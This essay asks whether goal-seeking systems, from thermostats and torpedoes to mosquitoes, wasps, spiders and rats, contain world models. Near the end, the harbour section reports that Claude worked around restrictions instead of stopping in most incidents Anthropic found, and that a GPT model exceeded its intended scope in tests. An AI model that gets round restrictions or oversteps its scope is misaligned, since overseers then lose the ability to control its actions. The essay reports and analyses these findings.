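Conant and Ashby's definition of a model is very weak. A card that lists the best heater setting for each amount of cold counts as a model of the cold, although nobody could use the card alone to work out how warm the room would be with a different setting. Suppose the house also had a shutter that kept the room at exactly 20 degrees in any weather. The best regulator would close the shutter every night, and this unvarying response would still count as a model. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024) makes the same objection about constant responses, and treats the theorem as a neat result about entropy that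 reveals little about models.

John Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, points out that the proof also assumes the regulator can observe the system's state directly, so it has nothing to reconstruct. He shows that a version of the theorem holds when the regulator has only indirect evidence, but this version proves only that the best regulator behaves as if it first estimated the state and then responded to the estimate, and its internal process could be quite different.

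Conant and Ashby admitted that some optimal regulators are not models, though they dismissed these as needlessly complex. They also called regulators that respond only to errors, as homing devices do, "primitive and demonstrably inferior". Their example is a cow, which generates more heat if its blood gets too cold, but uses this response only as a reserve. When icy air blows past the cow, nerves in its skin detect the cold, and its blood gets warmer without cooling first.

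Engineers have a stricter theorem, the internal model principle, which *The Algorithmic Regulator* (Ruffini, 2025) describes as the rigorous counterpart of Conant and Ashby's claim. Under certain conditions, a controller can cancel a class of disturbances perfectly only if it contains a copy of the process that generates them. To cancel a swell that rocks a ship every ten seconds, for example, it must contain something that oscillates every ten seconds. But the classical result covers only linear systems, and a device that only has to perform fairly well may not need such a copy. Ruffini's own theorem avoids these restrictions by counting any information that a regulator shares with its world as a model, a definition so broad that a key contains a model of its lock.

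### Beliefs for a doorstop

*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) repaired the theorem by changing what it means to have a model. Under its definition, a regulator has a model if an observer can treat the regulator's internal states as beliefs about its surroundings, and these beliefs change sensibly as information comes in.

A thermostat controls a heater that is either on or off. Each minute the room gains a degree if the heater is on and loses a degree if it is off. The thermostat then reads the temperature and turns the heater off at 22 degrees, turns it on at 20 and leaves it alone at 21. If the room starts at 20 with the heater on, it repeats the following cycle forever.

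| Temperature | Heater after the reading | What the thermostat "believes" |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | on | the room is at 20 or 21 |
| 21 | on | the room is at 20 or 21 |
| 22 | off | the room is at 21 or 22 |
| 21 | off | the room is at 21 or 22 |

The observer works out the thermostat's beliefs by listing the temperatures that occur with each state of the heater. These beliefs change much as a person's might. Someone who thought the room was at 20 or 21 degrees, and knew the heater was on, would expect 21 or 22 a minute later. After a reading of 22, they would know the room was at 22. The thermostat now believes only that the room is at 21 or 22, which is vaguer but still true. Virgo and colleagues allow an agent to forget information like this, but not to rule out a possibility that the evidence leaves open. If the thermostat's owner wants the room between 19 and 25 degrees, the thermostat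 also always "believes" that this goal is being met.

They prove that an observer can do this with every good regulator, meaning anything that can keep itself and its surroundings within acceptable limits indefinitely from at least one starting point. Conversely, anything that an observer can describe in this way is a good regulator. The proof is short because both descriptions use the same list of combinations.

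A doorstop is a good regulator too, since it keeps a door open. It has only one internal state, so it has a single, unchanging belief that the door is in a position where the doorstop will keep holding it. Virgo and colleagues call this model trivial and don't think anyone needs to take it seriously. They contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose beliefs change with every clue. Many systems lie between the two, and Virgo and colleagues leave the question of how to measure a model's triviality for later work.

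This repairs the theorem but removes most of its interest. The observer decides what the agent is, which outcomes are good and which combinations to include, and different choices would lead the observer to attribute different beliefs to the thermostat. Virgo and colleagues compare this to Dennett's intentional stance, and like Dennett they say that the patterns that make the description possible are real. But they reject Conant and Ashby's advice that a designer must begin by building a model. If a doorstop has a model, then having a model can't distinguish a planner from a torpedo.

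### Reading a model from an agent's choices

A thermostat has only one kind of goal. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a more demanding theorem about agents that can pursue many goals, including goals with several steps. Anyone who can watch such an agent's choices can use them to work out how its world behaves, to within a known margin of error.

The theorem assumes a world with a finite number of states, where the agent can get from any state to any other and has at least two actions in each. In a given state, each action leads to each next state with a fixed probability, called a transition probability. A world model is an estimate of all these probabilities. The agent can see which state it is in, and it always makes the same choice given the same goal and history.

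The **goal depth**, *n*, is the number of steps in a goal that the agent must complete in order. "Go to the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher" has a depth of 2. A goal can also include alternatives, such as "repair the machine or fetch an engineer". The **failure rate**, *δ*, measures how far the agent falls short of the best possible agent. If the best possible agent achieves a goal 80 per cent of the time, an agent with a failure rate of 0.25 achieves it at least 60 per cent of the time. The theorem assumes that the same failure rate applies to every goal up to depth *n*.

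The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a sticky door opens on 70 per cent of pushes, and a tester wants to discover this figure from the agent's choices alone. The tester gives the agent a goal with two alternatives:

- step left first, then push the door ten times and have it open at most *k* times; or
- step right first, then push the door ten times and have it open more than *k* times.

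The agent can't make the door less sticky, so it can only choose which bet to take, and its first step shows which one it chose. The tester repeats the question with larger values of *k*.

| *k* | Chance of at most *k* openings | Chance of more than *k* | Best first step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | right |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | right |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | left |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | left |

An agent that never makes a mistake switches from right to left at 7, so the tester estimates the probability as 7/10. Any true value between about 0.65 and 0.74 would produce the same switch, and more pushes would narrow the range. An agent with a failure rate of 0.5 may take a bet that is only half as likely to succeed as the other. It could choose wrongly at 6 and 7, where the two bets are close, but not at 5 or 8, so its switch could come at 6, 7 or 8. The tester can repeat the procedure for every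 action in every state.

Ten pushes make a goal of depth 21, because each push takes two steps (getting to the door and pushing it, then having it open or stay shut) and the opening move adds one. For a true transition probability *p*, Richens and colleagues prove that the error in the estimate is at most

√( 2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)) ).

If *p* is 0.5, the top of the fraction is 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. With *n* = 11 and no failures, the bound is √(0.5/10), or about 0.22.

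| Goal depth *n* | Failure rate *δ* | Largest possible error when *p* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0 | 0.22 |
| 101 | 0 | 0.07 |
| 101 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| 1,001 | 0.9 | 0.07 |

An error of 0.22 is large, since the estimate could be anywhere from 0.28 to 0.72. But in the bottom row, an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate on goals a thousand steps deep must contain as much information about this probability as a perfect agent limited to goals a hundred steps deep.

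The agent can still be ignorant of rare events. If an event has a probability of 0.01, the error bound for a perfect agent at depth 101 is 0.014, which is larger than the probability. The agent's choices might not distinguish this event from one that never happens.

Richens and colleagues also tried a simpler version of the procedure on agents in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents had learned about this world from 500 to 10,000 random steps. All of them failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption about failure rates. The procedure still worked, and with goals of depth 50, the average error in its estimates fell from 0.157 for the least experienced agents to 0.034 for the most experienced. However, these agents planned with an explicit learned model, which the procedure could not access. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure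 can recover an existing model, but it does not show that an agent built without a model would turn out to have one.

The assumption about failure rates is demanding. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *World Models in Pieces* that if an agent chooses only by its present state and goal, and is less than perfect, no failure rate below 1 can hold for goals of every depth. Small weaknesses compound, so an agent that is 99 per cent as good as possible at one step does less than 1 per cent as well as a perfect agent on a goal that requires that step 500 times.

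This is consistent with Richens and colleagues' theorem, which sets a maximum depth, but it suggests that real agents know some parts of their world much better than others. Lu and colleagues give the example of an agent using a website, where success may depend on a single step such as logging in. They therefore test an agent one transition at a time. Where it does well on goals that depend on a particular transition, its choices reveal that transition's probability quite precisely. Elsewhere, its behaviour doesn't show how the world works, and its model may be quite wrong without affecting anything it usually does.

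### Agents that look one step ahead

The error bound is useless at a depth of 1, because *n* − 1 is then zero. The second theorem by Richens and colleagues shows that this is due to a fact about short-sighted agents rather than a flaw in the proof. Even if an agent is perfect at every goal it has to achieve with its very next action, nobody can work out any limits on any transition probability from its choices.

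Their argument uses a world in which every action has the same effect. Suppose the agent can press a left or a right button to turn on a lamp, and both work with probability *p*. Either choice is perfect whatever *p* is, so the tester can't learn *p* from the choice. The tester also can't set up the kind of bet used with the sticky door, because a bet on ten presses is a goal with more than one step.

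The agent's choices may still contain some information. If it presses the right-hand button when its goal is to turn the lamp on, that button must be at least as likely to work as the left-hand one. But the two probabilities could be 0.9 and 0.2, or 0.02 and 0.01, or both 0.5, because a short-sighted agent needs to know only which action is best, not how likely it is to work.

A homing device seems to fit this description well, though not perfectly, since it corrects the latest error without regard to what will happen next. Richens and colleagues' short-sighted agent is perfect at every immediate goal, while the FIDO torpedo had one goal and was not perfect at it. FIDO also moved through a continuous world, most of which it couldn't detect. Richens and colleagues don't discuss homing devices, so applying their theorem to one is an interpretation.

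Having only one goal should make a system's choices less informative still. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a maze. Suppose an agent has learned how valuable each action is for reaching one square, and the value depends only on how many steps remain. If two squares are both five steps from the goal, moving to either has the same value, so you can't tell from the values which square an action leads to. Adding other goals can distinguish the squares, because they will usually be at different distances from some other goal.

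But an observer can learn something about a homing device's world from the fact that the device works. Suppose its rule moves the rudder one notch for every 10 degrees of error, and each notch turns the nose by *t* degrees. Each correction then removes *t*/10 of the error. The device settles on its target only if this fraction is between 0 and 2, so anyone who knows the rule and sees the device succeed can conclude that *t* is between 0 and 20. This only places one number within wide limits, but it is still more than the second theorem would allow for an immediate goal. Settling on a target is not an immediate goal, because it takes many corrections.

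Whether a large repertoire requires a world model depends on what is in the repertoire. A system could handle a million immediate goals with only information about which action is best for each, but a system that can pursue many goals that each take many steps must contain much more information about how its world works.

### Random choices and hidden states

The theorem about general agents assumes the agent never acts at random and can always see what state it is in. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions, though doing so has some drawbacks.

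If an agent may choose at random, its failure rate must be below 0.5 for the test to work. An agent that tosses a coin to decide which bet to take on the sticky door wins half the time, whatever *k* is. Since no agent can do better than win every time, the coin-tosser always does at least half as well as the best possible agent without knowing anything about the door. Below a failure rate of 0.5, the agent has to favour the better bet whenever the two chances of winning are far enough apart, so the tester can look for the point where its preference changes. Allowing random choice makes the estimate less precise. For a probability of 0.5 and a perfect agent at depth 101, the largest possible error rises from 0.07 to about 0.11.

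The result for hidden states is stranger, because it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. A blind agent can still bet on the sticky door and wander at random until it has pushed the door ten times. Since the goal has no time limit, this works as well as going straight there. The agent only has to know which bet is more likely to succeed, and it may not be able to tell when it has achieved the goal.

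Cifuentes points out that this result depends on defining goals by the true state of the world, and that a time limit might make it false. If the goals concern only what the agent can observe, and everything looks the same, the agent can perform perfectly without any information about its world. Animals and robots never see everything, so they may need to model only the part of the world that affects what they can observe, and nobody has yet worked out in general which part that is.

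Cifuentes also shows that the agent only has to be good at goals with two alternatives, such as having the door open five times in a row or stay shut three times in a row. If the agent prefers the first, the door probably opens more often than not. The original proof uses goals with far more alternatives, because the door could open seven times out of ten in 120 different orders.

### Information that the agent may not use

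Richens and colleagues conclude that any agent trained to be general must learn a world model. They say they have proved only that the agent's policy contains the model, not that the agent uses it to plan or knows anything in a deeper sense.

A lookup table shows how large this gap can be. Suppose someone writes down the best first step for each bet on the sticky door, from *k* = 0 to *k* = 10. The table has eleven rows, with "right" in the first seven and "left" in the last four. A tester can work out from the table that the door opens about 70 per cent of the time, but a machine that looks up its first step there never predicts what the door will do.

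The table has a world model under the broad definition, which requires only that someone could use the table's information to make predictions. This definition is reasonable for some purposes. It means, for example, that people can learn about a world they don't understand by questioning an agent that copes well in it. But the definition doesn't distinguish a planner from a machine that stores every answer.

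A complete table is impractical for a general agent, as it was for Block's talking machine. A world with only two states and two actions allows 48 basic goals of the kind that Richens and colleagues use, and so 48 × 48 = 2,304 sequences of two. Joining these sequences with "or" in every possible way gives 2²³⁰⁴ goals, a number with 694 digits. Many of these goals are equivalent, but their number grows so fast with the depth of the goals and the size of the world that a real agent could pursue them all only by compressing the table. The compressed version need not look like a map, however, and an agent that can pursue only some of the goals might manage with separate rules for each.

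An agent can have information that it has not learned to use. Letcher and colleagues trained agents to move a simulated two-jointed arm to any of four positions. The agents learned the value of each action for each goal, but not an explicit model of the arm. The researchers then extracted a model from these values and trained new policies entirely inside it. The new policies were nearly perfect at goals that the original agents had never trained on, such as making the arm turn at a given speed. The original agents' values therefore contained enough information about the arm's movement to support these goals, but using it required a separate program to extract it and further training.

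The best way to find out whether a system uses its model is to change the model and see whether the system's behavior changes. Bush and colleagues did something similar when they rewrote the Sokoban network's plan and the player took the longer path. A card with separate instructions for every journey would fail such a test, because changing one entry would affect only one journey, whereas adding a wall to a planner's map would change every route that passed through that spot. Richens and colleagues warn that these tests can be circular, since they assume that an agent with a model will adapt sensibly when someone alters the model. The warning is fair when an agent fails the test, because it might have a model and use it badly. It is less of a problem for positive results like the Sokoban one, where the player usually followed the altered plan.

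Wentworth describes conditions under which a system must store a model. Suppose a messenger spends the morning studying a building and finds out only in the afternoon which room to go to. The messenger could remember just one list of turns if there were only one possible room, but has to remember whatever might matter for any room if it could be any of them. Wentworth proves that if a system could later be given enough different tasks, and it makes the best possible decisions while remembering as little as possible, what it remembers must be equivalent to a complete set of probabilities for the state of the system it has to deal with.

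No animal makes perfect decisions or keeps its memory to the minimum, as these conditions require. But they suggest a plausible reason for a system to have a model: it has to gather information before it knows what it will need it for. The rats that explored a maze before it contained food were in this position. FIDO never was, because it had only one task and each correction depended only on the latest reading.

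## How simple are the simple cases?

FIDO's engineers knew that the torpedo's steering depended only on the latest reading, because they had built the circuit. Insects are often cited alongside it as simple goal-seekers, but the evidence for this comes from experiments, and sometimes from little more than anecdotes. The experiments support the comparison for some of the insects' behavior, but not all of it.

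### How a mosquito finds a person

Female yellow fever mosquitoes, *Aedes aegypti*, need blood to produce eggs. Liu and Vosshall (2019), in *General Visual and Contingent Thermal Cues Interact to Elicit Attraction*, call them "nature's human-seeking missiles". The mosquitoes rely on several cues that work at different distances.

| Cue | Rough range | What the mosquito does |
|---|---|---|
| carbon dioxide from breath | 10 to 50 metres | flies upwind, or across the wind if she loses the trail |
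| a dark shape | 5 to 15 metres | flies toward it |
| infrared radiation from skin | up to 0.7 metres | heads for the warmer side |
| warm air and moisture near skin | under 10 centimetres | lands and probes |

*Mosquitoes Use Vision to Associate Odor Plumes with Thermal Targets* (van Breugel, Riffell and colleagues, 2015) describes wind tunnel experiments that separated these cues to find out how they fit together. The researchers released 20 hungry females at a time and tracked their flight with cameras. Without added carbon dioxide, the mosquitoes ignored a dark object on the floor. When the researchers added a plume of the gas, the mosquitoes followed it and then flew to the object, which was about 10 centimetres outside the plume. Caltech's *Mosquitoes Use Smell to See Their Hosts* adds that they kept flying toward the object several seconds after leaving the gas. The researchers then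 tested heat with two clear glass objects, one at room temperature and one at 37 degrees. The mosquitoes preferred the warm one with or without carbon dioxide.

Van Breugel and colleagues concluded that a mosquito's responses to breath, sight and heat are separate reflexes, and that their order comes from the layout of the world. A mosquito that follows breath upwind will come within sight of a host, and flying toward the host brings her close enough to feel its heat. Her approach looks like a plan with stages because the cues usually come in this order. If van Breugel and colleagues are right, she is rather like several homing devices in one body, except that carbon dioxide switches on her interest in dark shapes.

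Liu and Vosshall disagree about that switch, having found nearly the opposite. In their experiments, dark objects attracted mosquitoes without any other cue, but warm objects did so only with carbon dioxide. The laboratories used different enclosures, so each may be right about its own conditions. Both laboratories agree that a mosquito's response to one cue can depend on another.

Mosquitoes also respond to heat from further away than earlier experiments suggested. Warm air rises, so a mosquito can detect it only at very close range, but skin also gives off infrared radiation. In *Thermal infrared directs host-seeking behaviour in Aedes aegypti mosquitoes*, Chandel, DeBeaubien and colleagues (2024) put 80 females in a cage a few centimetres from a plate at 34 degrees, about the temperature of skin. A plastic film blocked warm air but let infrared through. With carbon dioxide and the smell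 of a worn glove, 6.5 per cent of the mosquitoes on average were searching for a host at any moment. Adding infrared from the plate raised this to 12.9 per cent. Infrared alone had almost no effect, which may be why earlier researchers, who tested it alone, missed its role. With a larger plate, the mosquitoes still strongly preferred the warm side at 70 centimetres but had no preference at 90.

The sensor seems to be about as simple as FIDO's hydrophones. Chandel and colleagues propose that the radiation warms the tip of the antenna, which activates heat-sensitive nerve cells. Mosquitoes with a defective gene for one heat-activated protein lost the preference. Normal mosquitoes landed on the mesh opposite the plate, walked about and pushed their mouthparts through the mesh, although there was no skin on the other side, much like the torpedo pressing against the wall. The glove and plate worked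 as decoys, as the pipes did for the T-5.

A flight model from March 2026 describes a mosquito's approach with fewer than 30 numbers. In *Predicting mosquito flight behavior using Bayesian dynamical systems learning*, Zuo, Fei and colleagues (2026) tracked mosquitoes around painted spheres in still air and fitted equations that calculate a mosquito's acceleration from her position and velocity, plus random jitter. The equations also predicted how mosquitoes would gather around the head of a volunteer in white clothes and a black hood. According to Georgia Tech's *Why Mosquitoes Swarm Your Head* (2026), the mosquitoes flew around him as if he were an inanimate object.

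Part of this behaviour is simpler than homing. Near a source of carbon dioxide with no dark target, the mosquitoes slowed from 0.7 metres a second to 0.2 and hardly steered toward the source. Flying slowly keeps them near the gas for longer, so they accumulate there without aiming for it. They flew toward a black sphere that released no gas, passed it and left. When the sphere also released carbon dioxide, they circled it, and Zuo and colleagues could not reproduce the circling by adding the two separate responses.

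Their equations contain no memory, but more because of the method than because mosquitoes lack it. The tracks in their first experiment with a volunteer lasted 0.9 seconds on average, too short to reveal a slow change in a mosquito's state. *A persistent behavioral state enables sustained predation of humans by mosquitoes* describes such a change. After a false carbon dioxide signal lasting 5 seconds, females still fed on a blood substitute up to 14 minutes later. The state doesn't override all other responses. Meyerhof, Dhavan and colleagues (2025), in *Visual threat avoidance while host seeking by Aedes aegypti mosquitoes*, found that females searching for a host fled a sudden shadow, then quickly resumed the search once it had gone.

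Mosquitoes can also learn which hosts to avoid. Vinauger, Lahondère and colleagues (2018), in *Modulation of Host Learning in Aedes aegypti Mosquitoes*, exposed mosquitoes to a smell while shaking them, much as a host does when it swats or shivers. A day later, each mosquito flew into a Y-shaped tube and chose between an arm with the smell and an arm without it. Untrained mosquitoes strongly preferred the arm that smelled of a person, but trained ones showed no preference. Mosquitoes that had met the smell and the shaking at separate times behaved like untrained ones, so the change depended on experiencing the two together. Training also taught mosquitoes to avoid the smell of rats, but not of chickens.

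This learning has limits. Vinauger and colleagues gave trained mosquitoes two warm blood feeders, one with a scent they had learned to avoid. Fewer mosquitoes landed on the scented feeder, but those that did were as likely to start probing as those on the other. When the researchers interfered with a dopamine receptor, the mosquitoes no longer learned to avoid smells but still flew toward human odour.

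A mosquito's attraction to breath, dark shapes and warmth seems largely built in, but her recent past affects how strongly she responds, and learning can cancel the attraction of a particular smell. Dretske could count the learned response as the beginnings of a belief. Carbon dioxide affects her in several ways, but all of them help her find blood, so she has little of the breadth of response that Sterelny looks for. The learning also doesn't show that she predicts the results of her actions, because the shaking came whatever she did, and she could learn only that it went with the smell.

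### The wasp that repeats itself

The digger wasp *Sphex* is probably the best-known example of an insect that only seems intelligent. She brings a paralysed cricket to her burrow as food for her young, leaves it at the entrance and goes inside, apparently to inspect the burrow. Then she comes out and drags the cricket in. If someone moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she brings it back to the entrance and goes in again without it. In the version that Dennett and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made popular, this happened forty times, and the wasp never pulled the cricket straight in. Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for such mechanical behaviour.

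Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traced the anecdote to the French naturalist Henri Fabre, who moved one wasp's cricket forty times. But Fabre also tested a second colony of the same species, where the first wasp dragged the cricket straight in after two or three trials and her neighbours soon did the same. Dennett and Hofstadter took the story from the engineer Dean Wooldridge. Wooldridge's probable source goes on, in the same paragraph, to describe an American *Sphex* that stopped repeating herself, but Wooldridge left this out.

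The entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham tested that American wasp around 1900. Gerard Baerends, Walter Teschner and Jane Brockmann later repeated the test, in some cases on related wasps that hunt caterpillars.

| Observer | Result of moving the prey |
|---|---|
| Fabre, 1879 | forty repeats by one wasp, but only a few in another colony |
| The Peckhams, about 1900 | at most seven repeats by one wasp, tested on three days |
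| Baerends, 1941 | up to twenty repeats |
| Teschner, 1959 | three or four repeats at most in one species, up to twenty in another |
| Brockmann, 1985 | of 31 wasps, 12 repeated the visit all fifteen times, 10 dragged the prey in sooner, 5 gave up looking for it and 4 did not finish for other reasons |

Even the wasps that kept repeating the visit may have had good reason to. Teschner noticed that some wasps turn round inside the burrow, so going in again puts them in position to grab the prey. Brockmann thought the routine was almost certainly a way to keep the prey from getting stuck in the tunnel.

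On the other hand, a wasp that stops repeating the visit has not necessarily understood the situation. If the urge to inspect weakens each time she goes in, the loop will end without insight. The behaviour of Teschner's wasp number 91 is harder to explain this way. She was working on a steep slope, and six times she failed to grab her caterpillar fast enough after turning round. The seventh time, she gripped it in the middle instead of at the front, pulled it up above the entrance and held it back with her legs while she turned.

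The strongest evidence against the story comes from the rest of the wasps' behaviour. The species that repeated the visit up to twenty times for Baerends also looks after several nests at once. A female first visits a nest without food, and what she finds there affects how many caterpillars she brings for the rest of that day and the next. Baerends confirmed this with plaster nests whose contents he could change. So the same wasp may repeat a useless visit many times and also remember how much food each of her nests needs.

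### Catching prey with a guidance rule

Rosenblueth and colleagues ranked a cat that runs to where a mouse will be above an amoeba that follows its food. But a hunter can reach the meeting point without working out where it is. In the earlier example, the mouse starts 8 metres east of the cat and runs north at 3 metres a second, while the cat runs at 5. On the straight course that catches the mouse, the gap shrinks by 4 metres every second and the mouse stays due east of the cat throughout. The cat could therefore intercept the mouse by keeping it in the same compass direction.

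Missile engineers use a version of this rule called proportional navigation. The missile turns *N* times as fast as the line from it to the target:

turning rate of the missile = *N* × turning rate of the line to the target.

Suppose the cat starts by running straight at the mouse. After a tenth of a second, the line between them has swung 2.3 degrees north. If *N* is 3, the cat turns about 7 degrees north and keeps turning until the line stops swinging. If *N* is 1, the cat turns as fast as the line, so it always points at the mouse and follows the longer curved path.

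*Attack behaviour in naive gyrfalcons is modelled by the same guidance law* applies this rule to falcons. The rule reproduced 18 of 20 attacks by inexperienced gyrfalcons to within 1 per cent, compared with 14 for a rule that turns the bird toward its target's present position. These figures are somewhat generous because the researchers chose the best value of *N* for each flight. With a single value for every flight, the first rule reproduced 12 attacks and the second reproduced 5. The typical value of *N* was 1.2, so the young gyrfalcons did little more than chase. The same rule fits peregrines with a higher value of *N*.

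*Hawks steer attacks using a guidance system tuned for close pursuit* reports that a mixture of proportional navigation and another steering rule best describes how hawks attack. Fabian, Sumner and colleagues (2018), in *Interception by two predatory fly species*, explain the attacks of robber flies and killer flies by proportional navigation alone. If flies with tiny brains can intercept prey with this feedback rule, interception doesn't show that an animal predicts anything.

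But a good fit doesn't show that a bird has only the rule. *Raptors avoid the confusion effect by targeting fixed points* examines 62 attacks by hawks on dense swarms of bats. The hawks seemed to steer toward a fixed point in the swarm, and the researchers found no sign that a hawk's steering responded to the path of the bat it tried to grab. A guidance rule can explain how a hawk reaches such a point, but not how it selects one.

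Dragonflies seem to both react and predict. *Flight of the dragonflies and damselflies* gives success rates of 83 to 97 per cent for species that hunt from a perch. It also notes that their flight paths fit several guidance rules about equally well, so the paths alone can't show how they steer. Matteo Mischiati and colleagues studied their head movements instead. A dragonfly turns its head to keep its prey in view. They found that the head compensated for the body's turns as they happened, too quickly to be correcting an error the dragonfly had already seen. *Flexible prediction of opponent motion with internal representation in interception behavior* cites this work as evidence that pursuit relies on predictive models of the target.

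Recordings from single nerve cells also suggest prediction. Wiederman, Fabian and colleagues (2017), in *A predictive focus of gain modulation encodes target trajectories in insect vision*, found cells in dragonflies that become more sensitive just ahead of a moving target and less sensitive elsewhere around it. If something briefly hides the target, the sensitive area spreads forward along the target's expected path. *Fish couple forecasting with feedback control to chase and capture moving prey* suggests that fish separately forecast their prey's movement and their own.

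A dragonfly may therefore have a small world model that covers its own body and its prey for a fraction of a second. This is more than FIDO had, but less than the problem-solving view requires, because these experiments don't show a dragonfly comparing one course with another.

### A spider that walks away from its prey

*Portia*, the spider that makes detours while hunting, is a jumping spider that preys on other spiders. *Arthropod Intelligence?* describes an experiment that resembles the torpedo's wall. The spider starts on top of a tower, where it can see one display of lures made from dead spiders and another of dead leaves. Both displays are too far away to reach from the tower, and water, which *Portia* avoids, surrounds the platform. Each display has its own raised walkway. To reach the lures, the spider must climb down and walk directly away from them to get to the walkway that leads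 to them.

*Humans, fish, spiders and bees inherited working memory and attention* reports a test of fifteen species of spider-eating jumping spiders. Each species chose the correct route significantly more often than the wrong one, even though the spiders could neither see nor smell the prey from the base of the tower.

The simple rule about horizontal lines that Okasha describes might explain how *Portia* finds a route while it can see one. But the spider can no longer see the prey when it chooses a walkway, so it must remember something about the route or its starting point. A torpedo that follows walls needs no such memory. The spider's memory could still be quite limited. In one description quoted in the working-memory review, *Portia* plans only "the initial stage of its detour", which is all that choosing a walkway would require.

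Researchers often assume the simplest explanation until an experiment rules it out. *Is behavioural flexibility evidence of cognitive complexity?* argues that the starting assumption should depend on what we know about the animal. *Portia*, a jumping spider, hunts many kinds of spider in varied surroundings and has excellent eyesight, and jumping spiders have some of the largest brains among arachnids. These facts give some reason to expect complex abilities, but they can't replace an experiment in which the simple and complex explanations predict different behaviour.

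### A lever and a spoiled reward

Psychologists have run an experiment of this kind on rats. A hungry rat that gets food for pressing a lever will press it again, and there are two ways to explain this. The food may have strengthened a link between the sight of the lever and the act of pressing, so the rat now presses out of habit. Or the rat may have learned that pressing brings that food, and may press because it wants some.

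Outcome devaluation tests whether a rat presses a lever out of habit or to get food. After training, the experimenter lets the rat eat the food away from the lever and then makes the rat ill so that it develops an aversion to the food. The experimenter then returns the rat to the lever but gives it no food, because a rat that received the food it now dislikes could learn by trial and error to stop pressing. A rat that presses out of habit should press as often as before, since the illness has not affected the link between lever and pressing, while a rat that presses to get the food should press less.

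Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, used two foods to rule out other effects of the illness. Their rats earned one food by pressing a lever and received the other whatever they did. The researchers then injected the rats with lithium chloride, which made them ill, to give some an aversion to the earned food and others an aversion to the free food. Both groups had pressed the lever, eaten both foods and fallen ill, so a general dislike of the experiment would have affected them equally. In the test without food, the rats averse to the earned food pressed less than the others.

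Adams found in 1982 that this result depends on the amount of practice. Rats that had earned 100 rewards pressed less after the food became unattractive, but rats that had earned 500 pressed about as much as rats that still liked it. The pattern of reward matters too. Rats tend to stay sensitive to the food's value when the number of presses determines how much food arrives, and form habits more easily when food becomes available only after unpredictable intervals, because pressing faster then gains them little.

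In 1990, Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson turned this method into a criterion for belief and desire. They held that we should explain an animal's action by a belief and a desire only with experimental evidence that the action depends on both. Devaluation is the test for the desire. For the belief, they relied on Dickinson's requirement that the animal be sensitive to what its action causes.

Some behaviour that looks very purposeful fails the belief test. The psychologist Wayne Hershberger arranged a food bowl so that it retreated from a chick twice as fast as the chick approached, and came closer if the chick walked away. The chicks kept running after the bowl, even though, like the torpedo at the wall, they could have reached their target only by first moving away from it. The *Portia* experiments don't show whether the spider meets the criterion, because they changed neither the value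 of the prey nor the effects of the spider's movements.

The test for desire is harder to interpret than it looks. Bernard Balleine trained rats to press a lever for an unfamiliar food when they were not hungry. When he later made them hungry and tested them without giving them any food, they pressed more than before only if they had already eaten that food while hungry. So a rat may want food and still have to learn how valuable a particular food is to a hungry rat. This favours Spurrett's view that built-in signals such as hunger are not enough over Sterelny's view that they are.

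Devaluation therefore separates two ways of controlling an action, and one animal can use both. A rat that has earned 100 rewards adjusts its lever pressing to what the food is now worth, but after 500 the same rat might press out of habit. It still remembers that the food made it ill, and will refuse to eat pellets placed in front of it just after pressing the lever that used to deliver them.

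## What calling a system intelligent entitles us to expect

A rat that presses a lever out of habit and one that presses to get food behave the same until the food loses its value. Saying that a rat presses to get food is therefore a prediction about what it will do once the food loses its value. Calling a system intelligent is a similar prediction, and it matters most when the system's usual way of reaching its goal stops working.

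### Five entrances to a harbour

Suppose a noisy ship is anchored in a harbour with five entrances, and an unmanned craft is heading for it. If the craft steers toward the noise, a net across the entrance ahead will stop it. The craft will press against the net, and anyone who knows its rule can predict roughly where it will end up. If the craft plans its route from a chart, it will probably come in through one of the other four entrances, or up a creek the harbour master hadn't considered.

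An observer can be fairly confident that the planner will reach its goal, but may know very little about how. So blocking only the known routes is a poor way to stop a problem solver. Anthropic reported in October 2026, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, that in most of the incidents it had found, its model Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

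The prediction has limits. A planner can use only the routes it can find with the information it has, and it may have other goals or instructions that stop it from taking a route it has found. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will exceed its intended scope. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time without its usual safeguards, and the newer GPT-6 Astra never did.

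An observer can mistake a reflex for thought, or a planner for a reflex. An observer who credits the homing craft with thought wastes four nets. This mistake does more harm if the observer depends on the craft, for example to bring supplies, and expects it to get around an obstacle by itself. An observer who mistakes a planner for a reflex leaves four entrances open.

These mistakes can have very different costs. Suppose each net costs 1, losing the ship costs 100, and nets across all five entrances would stop even a planner. If *p* is the probability that the craft is a planner, the average cost is 1 + 100*p* with one net and 5 with five. Five nets therefore cost less on average when *p* is above 4 per cent, so the harbour master can sensibly prepare for a planner while believing that the craft is almost certainly a homing device.

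### Morgan's canon

Morgan's canon is the traditional rule against mistaking a reflex for thought. In *An Introduction to Comparative Psychology* (1894), the British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan advised against explaining an animal's action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one is enough.

Morgan watched his fox terrier, Tony, learn through trial and error to open a garden gate by lifting the latch with his head. The dog pushed his head through one gap in the railings after another until he happened to lift the latch, and with practice he gradually dropped the useless attempts. A passer-by who saw only the finished performance might have concluded that Tony understood latches, because it didn't show how he had learned.

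One successful action is weak evidence of thought, even in a creature that can think. James wrote that reflexes of self-preservation achieve the same ends that an animal at other times pursues deliberately, and that people can walk, button their clothes or even play the piano while thinking about something else.

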